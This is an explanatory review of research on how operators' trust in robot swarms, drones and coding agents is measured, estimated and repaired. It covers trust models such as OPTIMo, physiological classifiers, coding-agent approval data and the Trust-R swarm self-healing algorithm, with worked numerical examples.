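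*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest experiment in the series, an online study in which people were less willing to rely on swarms that had lost more robots, even after controlling for how many targets each swarm had found. They also thought that these swarms stayed together and avoided obstacles less well, found fewer targets and explored less efficiently. This supports the 2020 finding and suggests that the null result of 2021 came from the small sample or the different task.

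Capiola and colleagues interpret their results as support for system-wide trust, which goes somewhat further than the data, because participants rated the swarm as a whole. A swarm that has lost half its robots is worse than it was and has fewer to spare if more fail, even if it has found plenty of targets so far. To show that distrust had spread to the robots that still worked, an experimenter would need to ask people about those robots.

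People may also misjudge how much of a swarm has failed. In *Is something amiss?*, participants recruited online watched 21 30-second simulations and tried to detect failures and estimate their extent. The share of failed robots affected their detection, accuracy and confidence, but not linearly. An operator's trust could therefore closely follow the damage they perceive but still be badly calibrated to the actual damage.

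### Fighter pilots with four drones

*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* provides the main evidence against the spread of distrust. Joseph Lyons, who also took part in the swarm studies, and four colleagues tested 13 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator. Dolan (2024) summarises the results in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*.

*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a presentation by Mator and Piper given while data collection was still under way, describes an experiment in which each pilot flew six missions with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable. It lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of the mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack a ground target.

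The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, but dealing with it took more mental effort. In some missions, the experimenters also gave the drones different platform names, "SNAKE" and "LION", to see if this helped pilots tell them apart. The names made no clear difference.

Dolan's article attributes the result to the pilots' expertise, which is plausible, but the task may matter as much. One named drone made a visible error, and any pilot who missed it heard about it. Keller and Rice's participants had to work out how reliable each aid was while doing another task. Students given the pilots' task might also have judged each drone separately, but nobody appears to have tested this.

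With 13 pilots, the study also can't rule out a modest spread of distrust. Lyons stresses that the sample was small and that other researchers need to replicate the finding. The result doesn't contradict the 2024 swarm experiment, because judging four drones that a pilot can name and choose between is very different from judging a few hundred identical robots.

### When the whole group deserves less trust

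Component-specific trust is ideal only if the parts are independent, although researchers, including Mator and Piper in their slides, often treat it as the ideal. Whether an operator should trust the whole group less when one robot develops a fault depends on how the fault affects the other robots and what it indicates about them.

If 25 robots each carry items between two sites without communicating and one stops, the group delivers 4% less and the other 24 are as trustworthy as before. A fault can do more damage if the robots share directions. In the simulation in *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*, one of 25 robots gave its neighbours directions that were wrong by 90 degrees, and the other 24 collected only half as many items. An operator would have been right to expect much less from each of those 24, even though none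 of them was faulty.

The faulty robot kept the correct directions for its own use, and on average it collected more than the others. An operator who judged each robot separately by its output would therefore trust the faulty one most. In such a swarm, component-specific trust can lead to worse decisions than distrusting the whole swarm, unless the operator or the swarm can find the faulty robot and discount what it communicates.

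A group of robots can also fail when every robot works properly. In Walker and colleagues' experiment, a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time. If the 40 robots had split into eight separate groups of five, the swarm would have found no targets.

Even robots that never communicate may share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole fleet has faulty software, which would make every robot fail half its tasks, and that robots with sound software fail 2% of theirs. At first, an operator should expect each robot to fail about 7% of its tasks. If one robot then fails its first task, the chance that the software is faulty rises to about 74%, and the operator should expect each of the others to fail about 37% of the time. If the robot failed because it had hit a rock, its failure would reveal little about the others.

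The right response depends on a diagnosis that the operator may not be able to make by eye. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues asked people to spot degraded behaviour in a simulated search and rescue swarm and to decide whether faulty or malicious robots had caused it. Their accuracy depended on the kind of degradation, so some of the faults that matter most to the group could be among the hardest to recognise.

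## How a machine can detect that trust has fallen

A machine, like an experimenter, cannot observe an operator's trust. To respond to a loss of trust, it needs a trust signal, which is information about the operator's trust, or a change in it, in a form the machine can act on. Sometimes the operator supplies this signal directly. Otherwise the machine has to form a trust estimate, which it infers from the operator's reports, behaviour or bodily measurements.

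### Reports, behaviour and bodily measurements

These sources differ in what they require of the operator and in how soon they provide a reading. Any of them can also give a reading that looks like lost trust but has another cause.

| Source | Cost to the operator | How soon it arrives | What else could produce the same reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slider or button | Attention, often at the busiest moment | Within seconds, if the operator responds | A hasty press, or annoyance at the prompt |
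| Takeover or mode switch | Nothing extra | At once, but only when trust has fallen far enough to change behaviour | Confidence in manual control, a new goal, curiosity |
| Closer monitoring | Wearing or facing an eye tracker | Over seconds or minutes | Bad weather, a hard part of the task, nothing else to do |
| Heart rate or skin response | Wearing sensors | Usually within seconds | Surprise, physical effort, stress from another task |

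Reports are the only source in which operators describe their own trust. A machine can act on them without a model of the person. Trust-R, a method for robot swarms covered in the next section, takes a trust signal as its input. It is hard to get accurate reports often enough. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes an April 2014 study in which 21 roboticists supervised a simulated drone and pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. An icon and a vibrating gamepad encouraged them to answer every 5 to 10 seconds.

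In pilot runs, people often pressed "gained" or "lost" by accident when prompted. Xu then told participants to treat "unchanged" as the default, but several still found it hard not to press one of the other two buttons. Some presses therefore reflect a reaction to the prompt rather than a change in trust. Removing the prompts would avoid this, but the machine would then have to infer what it means when someone presses nothing, as with the trust slider described earlier.

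Behaviour is easier to record, but a takeover comes only after the operator has decided to stop relying on the machine. Operators can start monitoring it more closely before then. But as the railway study showed, people who monitor a system more do not always trust it less, so a machine that treated every long look as a sign of distrust would misjudge some operators.

### Estimating trust from successes and failures

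Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose an estimator that needs only a record of the robot's successes and failures and an occasional report. It works as follows:

- Each operator has two counts, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Their starting values represent the operator's trust before the first task.
- After a success, the model adds a weight wˢ to α. After a failure, it adds a weight wᶠ to β.
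- The trust estimate is α / (α + β).

The two counts define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, so the model also gives a range of plausible trust levels around the estimate. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, failures had a larger weight than successes, consistent with the asymmetry described earlier. In this made-up example, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 3.

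| What has happened | α | β | Trust estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Then one success | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Then five more successes | 14 | 5 | 0.74 |
| Then six more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

Twelve successes make up for one failure. In this model, more experience makes each fall smaller but doesn't reduce the number of successes needed to recover. If the counts had started at 80 and 20, the same failure would have lowered the estimate only to 0.78, but the robot would still have needed twelve successes to bring it back to 0.80.

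The level at which the estimate settles also depends on the weights. If a robot consistently succeeds at 90% of its tasks and each failure counts three times as much as a success, the estimate approaches 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3), which is 0.75. A trust rating is not necessarily an estimated success rate, so a value of 0.75 may not mean that the operator trusts the robot too little.

The starting counts and the two weights differ between people, so the model has to learn four numbers for each operator. It starts with values typical of earlier operators. The new operator reports their trust after every task in a short training session and occasionally after that. With each report, the model refits the four numbers to both the reports so far and the pattern among earlier operators. Between reports, the trust estimate changes only with the robot's record.

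Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an experiment published in 2017. In it, 39 people steered four simulated drones and searched the drones' images for threats, with help from an automated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's ratings, Guo and Yang treated the other 38 people as the earlier operators and gave the model the person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that.

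The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo (explained below). More frequent reports reduced the error from 0.085 with one report every 25 trials to 0.059 with one every second trial.

This comparison is weaker evidence for Guo and Yang's model than it looks. They ran all three models on the robot's performance alone, so OPTIMo lacked one of its main inputs, the operator's interventions. They also did not compare their model with simply repeating the operator's last trust report. Most participants' trust varied at first and then settled, so that rule might have done quite well.

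The error is also large compared with the changes a machine would need to detect. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, one failure of the aid lowered trust by about 4 or 5 points out of 100, while the model's typical error is about 7 points. This may matter less if the model is off by a steady amount for each person, because the estimate would still fall when trust fell. The model's estimates were wrong for a minority of participants. Four people reported very low trust almost throughout, however the detector performed, and others reported trust that rose and fell in ways the detector's record did not explain.

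A more basic problem is that the model cannot observe a fall in trust between reports and only infers one from the robot's failure. If the operator doesn't notice the failure, the estimate drops anyway, and if the robot doesn't detect it, the estimate rises. For example, the arm that threw away a reusable thermos might have logged a success. *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* (Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad) describes an earlier experiment in which people's trust behaviour depended on how well they thought the robot was doing compared with how well it actually did.

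The earlier experiment also shows why researchers need to check a trust estimate against people's own ratings. In that experiment, the ratings did not predict the trust model's score. The team then added factors such as perceived risk to the model and tested it over four sessions with a small humanoid robot. This time, the ratings predicted the score.

The Beta model assumes constant reliability, so it is least suited to a robot whose performance degrades after a long period of good work. Like the running average described earlier, its estimate would fall very slowly, even if the operator had already lost most of their trust. Giving older counts less weight would make the estimate respond faster, but Guo and Yang did not test this and leave changing reliability to future work.

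### Adding what the operator does

Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015. It is designed for supervisory control, and it treats the operator's interventions as evidence of trust. Technically it is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of quantities linked by probabilities that the model updates at every time step. Instead of a single number, OPTIMo keeps a probability for each of 300 possible trust levels between 0 and 1. In its more detailed version, it updates them every three seconds:

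1. It shifts the probabilities up or down according to how well the robot performed and whether its performance has just changed.
2. It works out how likely the operator would have been to intervene at each trust level, and lowers the probability of levels that do not fit what the operator did.
3. If the operator has pressed a trust button, it favours changes in the reported direction, with an allowance for misclicks. If the operator has given a full trust rating, it favours levels close to that rating.
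4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The first step uses a formula much like Lee and Moray's:

expected trust = previous trust + b + c × performance + d × change in performance

Xu reports one participant's values as b = −0.0089, c = 0.0153 and d = 0.0029. If performance is 1 when the robot works and 0 when it fails, each three-second period in which the robot works raises this person's expected trust by 0.0064. The first period of failure lowers it by 0.0118, and each consecutive one after that lowers it by 0.0089. Thirty seconds of failure would lower expected trust by about 0.09, and the robot would then need to work for about 42 seconds to restore it.

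In the second step, the chance of an intervention depends on the person's general tendency to intervene, their current trust, any recent change in that trust, and whether the task's target has just changed. For the same participant, if trust is steady and the target has not changed, the chance is 99.6% at a trust level of 0.80 and about 9% at 0.85. People's behaviour is unlikely to change this sharply, and the steep threshold probably reflects the small amount of data, which came from five short sessions.

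These values show how a takeover affects the model's estimate of trust. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to trust levels of 0.80 and 0.90, and the operator then takes over. If the target has not changed, the probability of 0.80 rises to almost 1, because an operator at 0.90 would hardly ever intervene. The odds stay even if the target has just changed, because an intervention is then expected at either level.

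The data came from the 21 roboticists mentioned above, who rated their trust in a simulated drone after each of ten sessions. The drone followed the edges of features such as a highway, a forest path and a coastline in satellite images, and the roboticists could steer it at any time. Xu fitted a separate version of OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict the ratings from the last five. The table compares OPTIMo with three alternatives. In the last column, a significant correlation means that the predictions rose and fell with that person's ratings.

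| Model | Average error (0–1 scale) | People with a significant correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPTIMo, updated once per session | 0.12 | 7 of 21 |
| OPTIMo, updated every 3 seconds | 0.16 | 7 of 21 |
| Lee and Moray's model, fitted to each person | 0.32 | 2 of 21 |
| Lee and Moray's model, fitted to everyone, with extra performance data | 0.14 | Not applicable |
| Running total of trust-button presses | No common scale | 8 of 21 |

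OPTIMo had the lowest error, and even the three-second version did much better than the personal version of Lee and Moray's model. But that model used only the robot's failures, while OPTIMo also used the interventions and the button presses, so some of OPTIMo's advantage may come from having more data rather than from how it combines the data. The pooled version of Lee and Moray's model came close to OPTIMo, but it used a record of when the drone had lost sight of its target, which a robot would not normally have while working.

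A running total of the "gained" and "lost" button presses followed the ratings of slightly more people than OPTIMo did, although each correlation is based on only five ratings. If operators are willing to press a button every few seconds, a designer may need little else to see whether trust is rising or falling. But OPTIMo also estimates the level of trust and can update that estimate when nobody presses a button.

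Xu found that Xu's own model outperformed the existing models tested, and Guo and Yang found the same for theirs. Their results conflict on whether OPTIMo is better than Lee and Moray's model, though differences in the tasks and inputs could easily explain the conflict. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues argue that trust models made for separate domains can't be compared, and that no common scale exists for judging their accuracy. Xu's participants were also unusually experienced, with an average of four years programming mobile robots, and may have judged a failure more by its likely cause than other people would.

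Xu's method, TACtiC, makes the robot drive more cautiously when its estimate of the person's trust drops. A design called the trust-POMDP includes trust in the robot's planning.

### Heart rate, skin and eyes

Bodily measurements could track trust between reports without interrupting anyone. *TIP* (2023), a paper on trust in teams of several people and robots, cites a classifier by Hu and colleagues that distinguishes trust from distrust using the brain's electrical activity and the skin's electrical response. In a 2019 study, Lu and Sarter inferred trust from eye movements, including how long people fixated on a point. Guo and Yang, who review this work, object that such sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise.

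More recent tests have used measurements that are easier to take. Alzahrani (2025), in *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, recorded skin response, blood volume pulse, heart rate, skin temperature and blinking while people interacted with robots. Heart rate and skin temperature differed between trust and distrust, and Alzahrani reports that these measures could predict trust in real time. A later study in the same thesis also found usable evidence in people's faces and voices, which can be recorded with just a camera and a microphone.

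These results support the idea that a person's body responds differently when they trust a robot, but they are weaker evidence that a machine could use that response to detect lost trust during a demanding task. A robot that suddenly swerves may raise its operator's heart rate because the operator is startled, or because steering it back takes effort. Someone who expected the swerve and had never trusted the robot might react less than someone who had trusted it completely.

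The classifiers also have to learn from some other measure of trust. Alzahrani's analysis of faces and voices classified people's decisions as trusting or distrusting, so it predicts reliance at least as much as attitude. If an operator follows a robot they distrust because there is no time to do anything else, a classifier trained on decisions would learn to label that person's bodily state "trust", and better sensors would not correct the error.

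Alzahrani compared competitive and collaborative tasks and used further training to improve accuracy across them, which suggests that a classifier trained in one setting does not transfer perfectly to another. Time may also matter. In *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, Konishi studied people in two driving-simulator sessions a week apart, using automation that still needs the driver's constant attention. Konishi predicted trust from behaviour, bodily measurements and the surroundings, and found that trust changed differently in the two sessions, although one model might be able to cover both.

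Even an accurate classifier could raise many false alarms, because sharp losses of trust are probably rare. Suppose that trust falls sharply in 5 of every 100 minutes, and that the classifier is right 80% of the time whether or not trust has fallen. It would flag four of those five minutes but also raise 19 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. If the robot stopped to apologise at every alarm, its operator would soon have reason to trust it less. The classifier would be more useful if the robot acted on an alarm only when its own records also showed a recent failure.

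### What a takeover can mean

Interventions are the clearest behavioural sign available to most machines that trust has fallen. In Xu's study, the share of a session that participants spent intervening was strongly related to their trust rating, whereas the robot's own count of its failures was only weakly related to it (p = 0.08).

In the same study, participants went through each scenario twice. They intervened about as often the second time, but their trust ratings had changed significantly. A machine that monitored only interventions would not have detected this change.

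Rising self-confidence can lead an operator to take over from a robot even when their trust in it has not fallen, which makes takeovers harder to interpret. Suppose an operator's trust stays at 0.80 while an afternoon's practice raises their self-confidence from 0.70 to 0.85. Their self-confidence now exceeds their trust, so they start to take over, although the robot is working as well as before.

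OPTIMo would probably infer a fall in trust when a person takes over more often because their self-confidence has grown. It accounts for differences between people by giving each person a fixed tendency to intervene, but it has no variable for growing self-confidence. The robot might therefore become more cautious unnecessarily.

A changed goal is easier to recognise in an experiment than in practice. Xu's software could allow for a new target because the researchers had planned the targets and logged each change. A delivery robot has no such log when its operator decides to send it to another building, so the operator's takeover may be the first evidence of the new goal.

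The operator's actions after taking over can help show why they did so. If they steer the robot back to its original route, they were probably correcting it, whereas steering it towards another building suggests that the goal has probably changed. The route doesn't separate low trust from high self-confidence, because the operator would follow the original route in both cases. The robot's recent performance helps somewhat with this, since a takeover just after a failure is more likely to reflect lost trust than one during an hour of faultless work.

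When these clues conflict, a machine could ask the operator a single question after getting control back, such as whether the robot made a mistake or the plan changed. This would interrupt less than a prompt every few seconds, and the operator would no longer be steering. None of the studies described here tested such a question, and people might answer it as hastily as they pressed Xu's buttons.

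### Approvals and interruptions of software agents

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands for a developer. Many ask for permission before they act, and developers can approve or refuse each action, interrupt the agent, or let it continue without asking. These choices leave far larger records than any laboratory experiment, but they may not be a reliable measure of trust.

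Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose over the same range of experience, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps.

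Experienced users use automatic approval more than new users do, and they also interrupt the agent more. Automatic approval would suggest more trust and interruption less, so these users have more likely changed how they supervise. A developer who reviews each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but one who has turned the requests off has to interrupt it. The interruption rate can therefore rise even if nobody's trust has changed.

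Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. But it adds that Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. Selection could also contribute, because developers who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Individual approvals are even weaker evidence of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The same users are unlikely to distrust the agent's plans while trusting nearly all of its actions. They probably give plans more attention because plans are longer, rarer and closer to what developers care about.

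In a supporting experiment from the same article, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding task in a test environment, where one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If people approve 86% of dangerous commands and 97% of requests in general, an approval is very weak evidence that they have judged the action to be safe.

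The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with real data to lose. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the decline within sessions is consistent with research on repeated security warnings.

Independent survey evidence also suggests that approval is not a simple sign of trust. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not, although knowing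 of such problems should have made them approve less if approval simply reflected trust. Perhaps people who use agents heavily hear of more incidents and have less patience for approval requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants' decisions about what to let an agent do depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it suited the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The same developer might let an agent do anything in a disposable copy of a project but approve each step on a live system. A change in permission settings may therefore reflect a change in the possible damage rather than in trust in the agent.

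Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Refusals are also ambiguous, since a developer who rejects one command may still want the agent to continue with the same approach. A system that changed its plan after every refusal would sometimes abandon work the developer was happy with.

The usage figures compare people with different amounts of experience. To detect lost trust, researchers would need to follow the same person from before an agent's mistake to after it. The survey by Wu and colleagues comes closer because it asked why developers step in. They did so when the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. All of these may lower trust, but a misunderstanding can also result from an unclear instruction, in which case the developer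 needs to correct the request and may have no reason to trust the agent less.

Some of this evidence is also disappearing. Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, so many developers no longer see most permission requests. They can still interrupt the agent or reject its plans, and these actions are probably better evidence because a developer has to notice something first.

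## A trust signal for a robot swarm, step by step

An operator who loses trust in a swarm can usually do little except send another command, and a badly timed command may add to the disorder. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2019) proposed an alternative, Trust-R, in *Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing*. The operator signals the loss of trust to the swarm, and each robot then changes how much weight it gives to its neighbours' motion. Jia's 2021 master's thesis, which has the same title, describes the method and its tests at length.

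The signal contains a lower trust rating, the behaviour the operator expects, and how serious the fault seems (low, medium or high). For example, an operator might signal that robot 4 should be flying east at 1.0 m/s and that its fault is serious. Jia argues that acting on such signals should reduce unnecessary interventions, such as diverting the swarm or giving it extra points to pass through, which delay the mission.

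### How averaging spreads a fault

Like the swarm in Walker and colleagues' experiment, the robots here average their motion with that of their neighbours, but they average speed as well as heading:

new velocity = (own velocity + sum of neighbours' velocities) / (number of neighbours + 1)

Suppose three robots are all in contact. Two fly at their assigned speed of 1.0 m/s, but a damaged motor limits the third to 0.3 m/s. After one update, the healthy robots slow to 0.77 m/s. The third can't speed up, so the next update slows the other two to 0.61 m/s.

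Jia's simulations update twice a second. At that rate, the healthy robots would slow to 0.31 m/s after five seconds if nothing else pulled them back towards their assigned speed. The operator would then see three slow robots and could not tell from their speeds which one was damaged.

Jia calls a robot faulty if its behaviour is wrong but correctable, and failed if nothing can correct it. In this example, the robot with the damaged motor has failed. The other two become faulty only because they average their speeds with that robot's.

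### From trust levels to a new speed

Trust-R works as follows:

1. Each robot calculates the velocity it should have from a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' velocities. It compares this with the velocity its sensors measure.
2. If the difference is below 10%, the robot counts as trusted and has a trust level of 1. Between 10% and 50%, it counts as faulty and has a level of 0.5. Above 50%, it counts as failed and has a level of 0.
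3. Each pair of robots has a communication quality between 0 and 1, which depends on their trust levels and the distance between them.
4. Each robot updates its velocity with a new weighted average. The weight of its own velocity is its trust level, and the weight of each neighbour's velocity is the quality of their link. The robot divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. If the robot is slower than this average, it increases its motor output in proportion to the shortfall.
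6. Robots move closer to their trusted neighbours, and failed robots should gradually drop out of contact.

The thresholds in the second step apply only to the size of the deviation, which is an imperfect guide to whether the deviation can be corrected. A healthy robot in a strong gust could be classed as failed, and one with a permanently weak motor could be classed as faulty.

In Jia's simulations, the quality of a link between two robots 4 to 12 m apart is:

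quality = ½(gᵢ + gⱼ) × η × exp(−γ(d − 4)/8)

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the two trust levels and d is the distance in metres. The factor η lowers the quality for most pairs that include a faulty or failed robot, and γ sets how fast quality declines with distance. Below 4 m the exponential term drops out, and from 12 m the quality is zero. The published settings give these values:

| Pair of robots | Quality up to 4 m | Quality at 8 m |
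| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted and trusted | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Trusted and faulty | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Trusted and failed | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Faulty and faulty | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Faulty and failed | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Failed and failed | 0 | 0 |

The link between two faulty robots is worse than the link between a trusted robot and a failed one, so it is harder for faulty robots to confirm each other's errors.

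Now take the three robots again, all within 4 m of one another and with the right trust levels. A healthy robot gives its own speed a weight of 1, its healthy neighbour a weight of 1 and the failed robot a weight of 0.2:

(1 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3) / 2.2 = 0.94 m/s

Plain averaging gave 0.77 m/s, so Trust-R removes about three quarters of the speed loss in this update. The healthy robot's actual speed of 1.0 m/s is about 7% above the new average, so the robot remains trusted.

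The failed robot gives its own speed no weight. Its two links each have a quality of only 0.2, but it divides by the sum of the two qualities, so each neighbour counts for half. Its expected speed is therefore 1.0 m/s, which its motor cannot deliver. The low link quality limits the failed robot's influence on the healthy robots, but does not limit their influence on it.

A faulty robot is easier to help. If the third robot flew at 0.8 m/s, its weighted average speed would be 0.95 m/s, and Trust-R would increase its motor gain by about 0.19. Pang and Liu (2020) note in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, a later version of the work, that a larger input can compensate for a worn motor at cruising speed but not for one already at its limit.

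Weighting slows the spread of a fault without stopping it. If the failed robot stayed within 4 m and nothing else held the healthy robots at their assigned speed, they would still slow to 0.57 m/s after ten updates. After nine updates, the failed robot's speed would be slightly less than 50% below its neighbours', so Trust-R would count it as merely faulty and give it more weight.

This is a good reason to isolate failed robots completely. It is also a reason to obtain the operator's expected speed, because a robot flying at 0.3 m/s would always count as failed if compared with 1.0 m/s.

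### What Trust-R takes from an older algorithm

Liu and colleagues built Trust-R on the weighted mean subsequence reduced algorithm, or WMSR. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), each robot running WMSR removes neighbours' values that are extreme compared with its own and those of its other neighbours, then averages the rest. The setting F limits how many it can remove at each extreme. With F set to 1, a healthy robot in the example would ignore the speed of 0.3 m/s and stay at 1.0 m/s.

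The equations in Jia's thesis contain no step that removes extreme values. Every neighbour in range still has some weight, unless both robots have failed. Trust-R is therefore closer to ordinary averaging weighted by trust, and WMSR's mathematical guarantee does not apply to it.

That guarantee depends on how the robots are connected. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots within it, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its own group. In a (2F + 1)-robust network, the healthy robots will agree on a value within the range of their starting values, provided none of them has more than F misbehaving neighbours. Six robots that are all in contact with one another form a 3-robust network, so they could tolerate one misbehaving robot.

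This condition is sufficient but not necessary. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) gives a minimum of (F + 1)-robustness for the same case. Between these two levels, whether agreement is reached depends on the network, and *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) reports that some 2F-robust networks fail to agree.

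One large advantage of WMSR over Trust-R is that nobody has to identify the misbehaving robots, but WMSR also discards values from healthy ones. The 2022 survey gives an example of a well-connected network whose members never agree even though all are healthy. Trust-R avoids this problem if its trust levels are right, because a trusted robot always gives weight to other trusted robots in range.

### Three simulated faults

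Jia simulated six robots in a 60-by-60-metre area. They started on a circle with a radius of 8 m, all pointing towards its centre, and had to agree to fly east at 1.0 m/s. Jia ran each fault once with and once without Trust-R:

- In the motor simulation, one robot could not exceed 0.5 m/s or turn faster than 0.5 radians per second.
- In the sensor simulation, one robot's speed and turning rate rose and fell in a wave with an amplitude of 1.5 m/s.
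- In the wind simulation, robots that crossed a 15-metre square picked up an extra 0.25 m/s towards the north and turned off course at 0.1 radians per second.

| Simulation | Result without Trust-R | Time to agree on speed with Trust-R | Time to agree on heading with Trust-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | Agreement on speed after 19 s and heading after 25 s | Not applicable | Not applicable |
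| Motor | No agreement on speed within 50 s; heading off by 57° | 16 s | 25 s, off by 6° |
| Sensor | No agreement | 15 s | 15 s, on course |
| Wind | No agreement | About 15 s | About 20 s |

These are large improvements in the behaviour of the robots that stayed together. Jia also reports better connectivity, using a measure that is 0 when a swarm has split and equals the number of robots when every link is perfect. In the motor simulation, connectivity fell to 0 without Trust-R and rose to 4.8 with it.

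That comparison exaggerates the benefit. The score of 0 includes the slow robot, which had lost contact with the others, while the score of 4.8 covers only the five robots that remained after Trust-R isolated it. The slow robot dropped out in both runs, after 35 seconds with Trust-R and 40 to 50 seconds without it. The speeds and headings are better evidence because they show that the other robots stopped following the slow one.

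Trust-R's movement rule may also contribute less to isolation than Jia suggests. The thesis gives a proof that robots stay closer to those they trust, but it leaves out γ, which also affects the pull between two robots. With the published settings and all else equal, the pull at 8 m is about a quarter stronger between a trusted and a failed robot than between two trusted ones. A slow robot may become isolated just because it can't keep up.

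In the wind simulation, robots 2 and 3 entered the wind first and, without correction, drew robots 4 and 5 in after them. With Trust-R, robots 3 and 4 regained full trust after the wind had passed, but the swarm permanently lost robot 2, which was out of range although nothing was wrong with it. Jia leaves rescuing such robots to future work.

The algorithm contains no randomness, so repeating a run would give the same result. But each fault was tested from only one starting arrangement. A different layout, or a fault just below one of the thresholds, might produce a less impressive recovery.

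### The missing operator

In these simulations, the trust signal came from software instead of a human operator. The software calculated each robot's trust level from its motion, so it also made the diagnosis that the operator was supposed to make. The simulations are therefore evidence about automatic fault handling, but they don't show whether a person could notice a fault, judge its severity and send a useful signal in time.

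The calculated trust also differs from the human trust in the experiments described earlier. Jia assumed that human trust varies linearly with the swarm's performance, and the three trust levels only roughly approximate that relation. For example, a robot that is 11% too slow has the same trust level as one that is 49% too slow. The calculation doesn't account for earlier failures or give extra weight to bad performance.

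After the wind passed, the software restored full trust to robots 3 and 4 as soon as they flew normally. A human operator's trust would probably return more slowly. If the operator's signals controlled the links, the two robots might stay isolated longer than necessary, and one might drift out of range in the meantime.

Timing could be an even larger problem. In Xu's drone study, prompts encouraged people to report changes in trust every 5 to 10 seconds. Robots in Jia's simulations would update 10 to 20 times in that interval. As the plain averaging example showed, that could be long enough for healthy robots to become almost as slow as the failed one. A practical version would probably need to detect failures automatically for the first few seconds, then use the operator's signal as a correction.

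### When most robots share a fault

Jia assumes that faulty robots are a minority, so the swarm can correct itself by following the trusted ones. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose the earlier example is reversed. Two of the three robots can fly at only 0.3 m/s, perhaps because they have the same worn part, while the third still flies at 1.0 m/s. All three start with full trust.

The robots' average speed is 0.53 m/s. The healthy robot is 88% above this, so Trust-R counts it as failed, while the slow robots are 44% below it and count only as faulty. At the next update, the healthy robot gives its own speed no weight and slows to 0.3 m/s. All the robots now move at the same speed, so the software would give them full trust, even though the swarm is moving at less than a third of its assigned speed.

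An operator's signal would be most valuable here, because the operator knows the expected speed and the robots cannot learn it from one another. If the signal gave that speed as 1.0 m/s, Trust-R would count the two slow robots as failed and the healthy one as trusted. The healthy robot would still slow to 0.8 m/s at the first update, but it would no longer treat the slow robots' speed as correct.

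Even a perfect signal could not save the mission, because Trust-R mainly deals with failed robots by excluding them, which here would leave only one robot. If the same software error had made every robot fail, an accurate signal would set all the trust levels to 0. Every weight would then be zero, and the averaging formula would divide by zero. An operator who rightly distrusts the whole swarm needs another option, such as landing it.

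### Trust in repaired swarms

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams*, tested whether correcting a swarm's behaviour also restores people's trust in it. They simulated swarms with faults from internal and external causes. People trusted the corrected swarms more than faulty ones but less than normal ones.

An intermediate level of trust may well be the right response to a repaired swarm. The swarm might fly in the correct direction but have left a robot behind, so it would have fewer robots to spare, like the damaged swarms described earlier.

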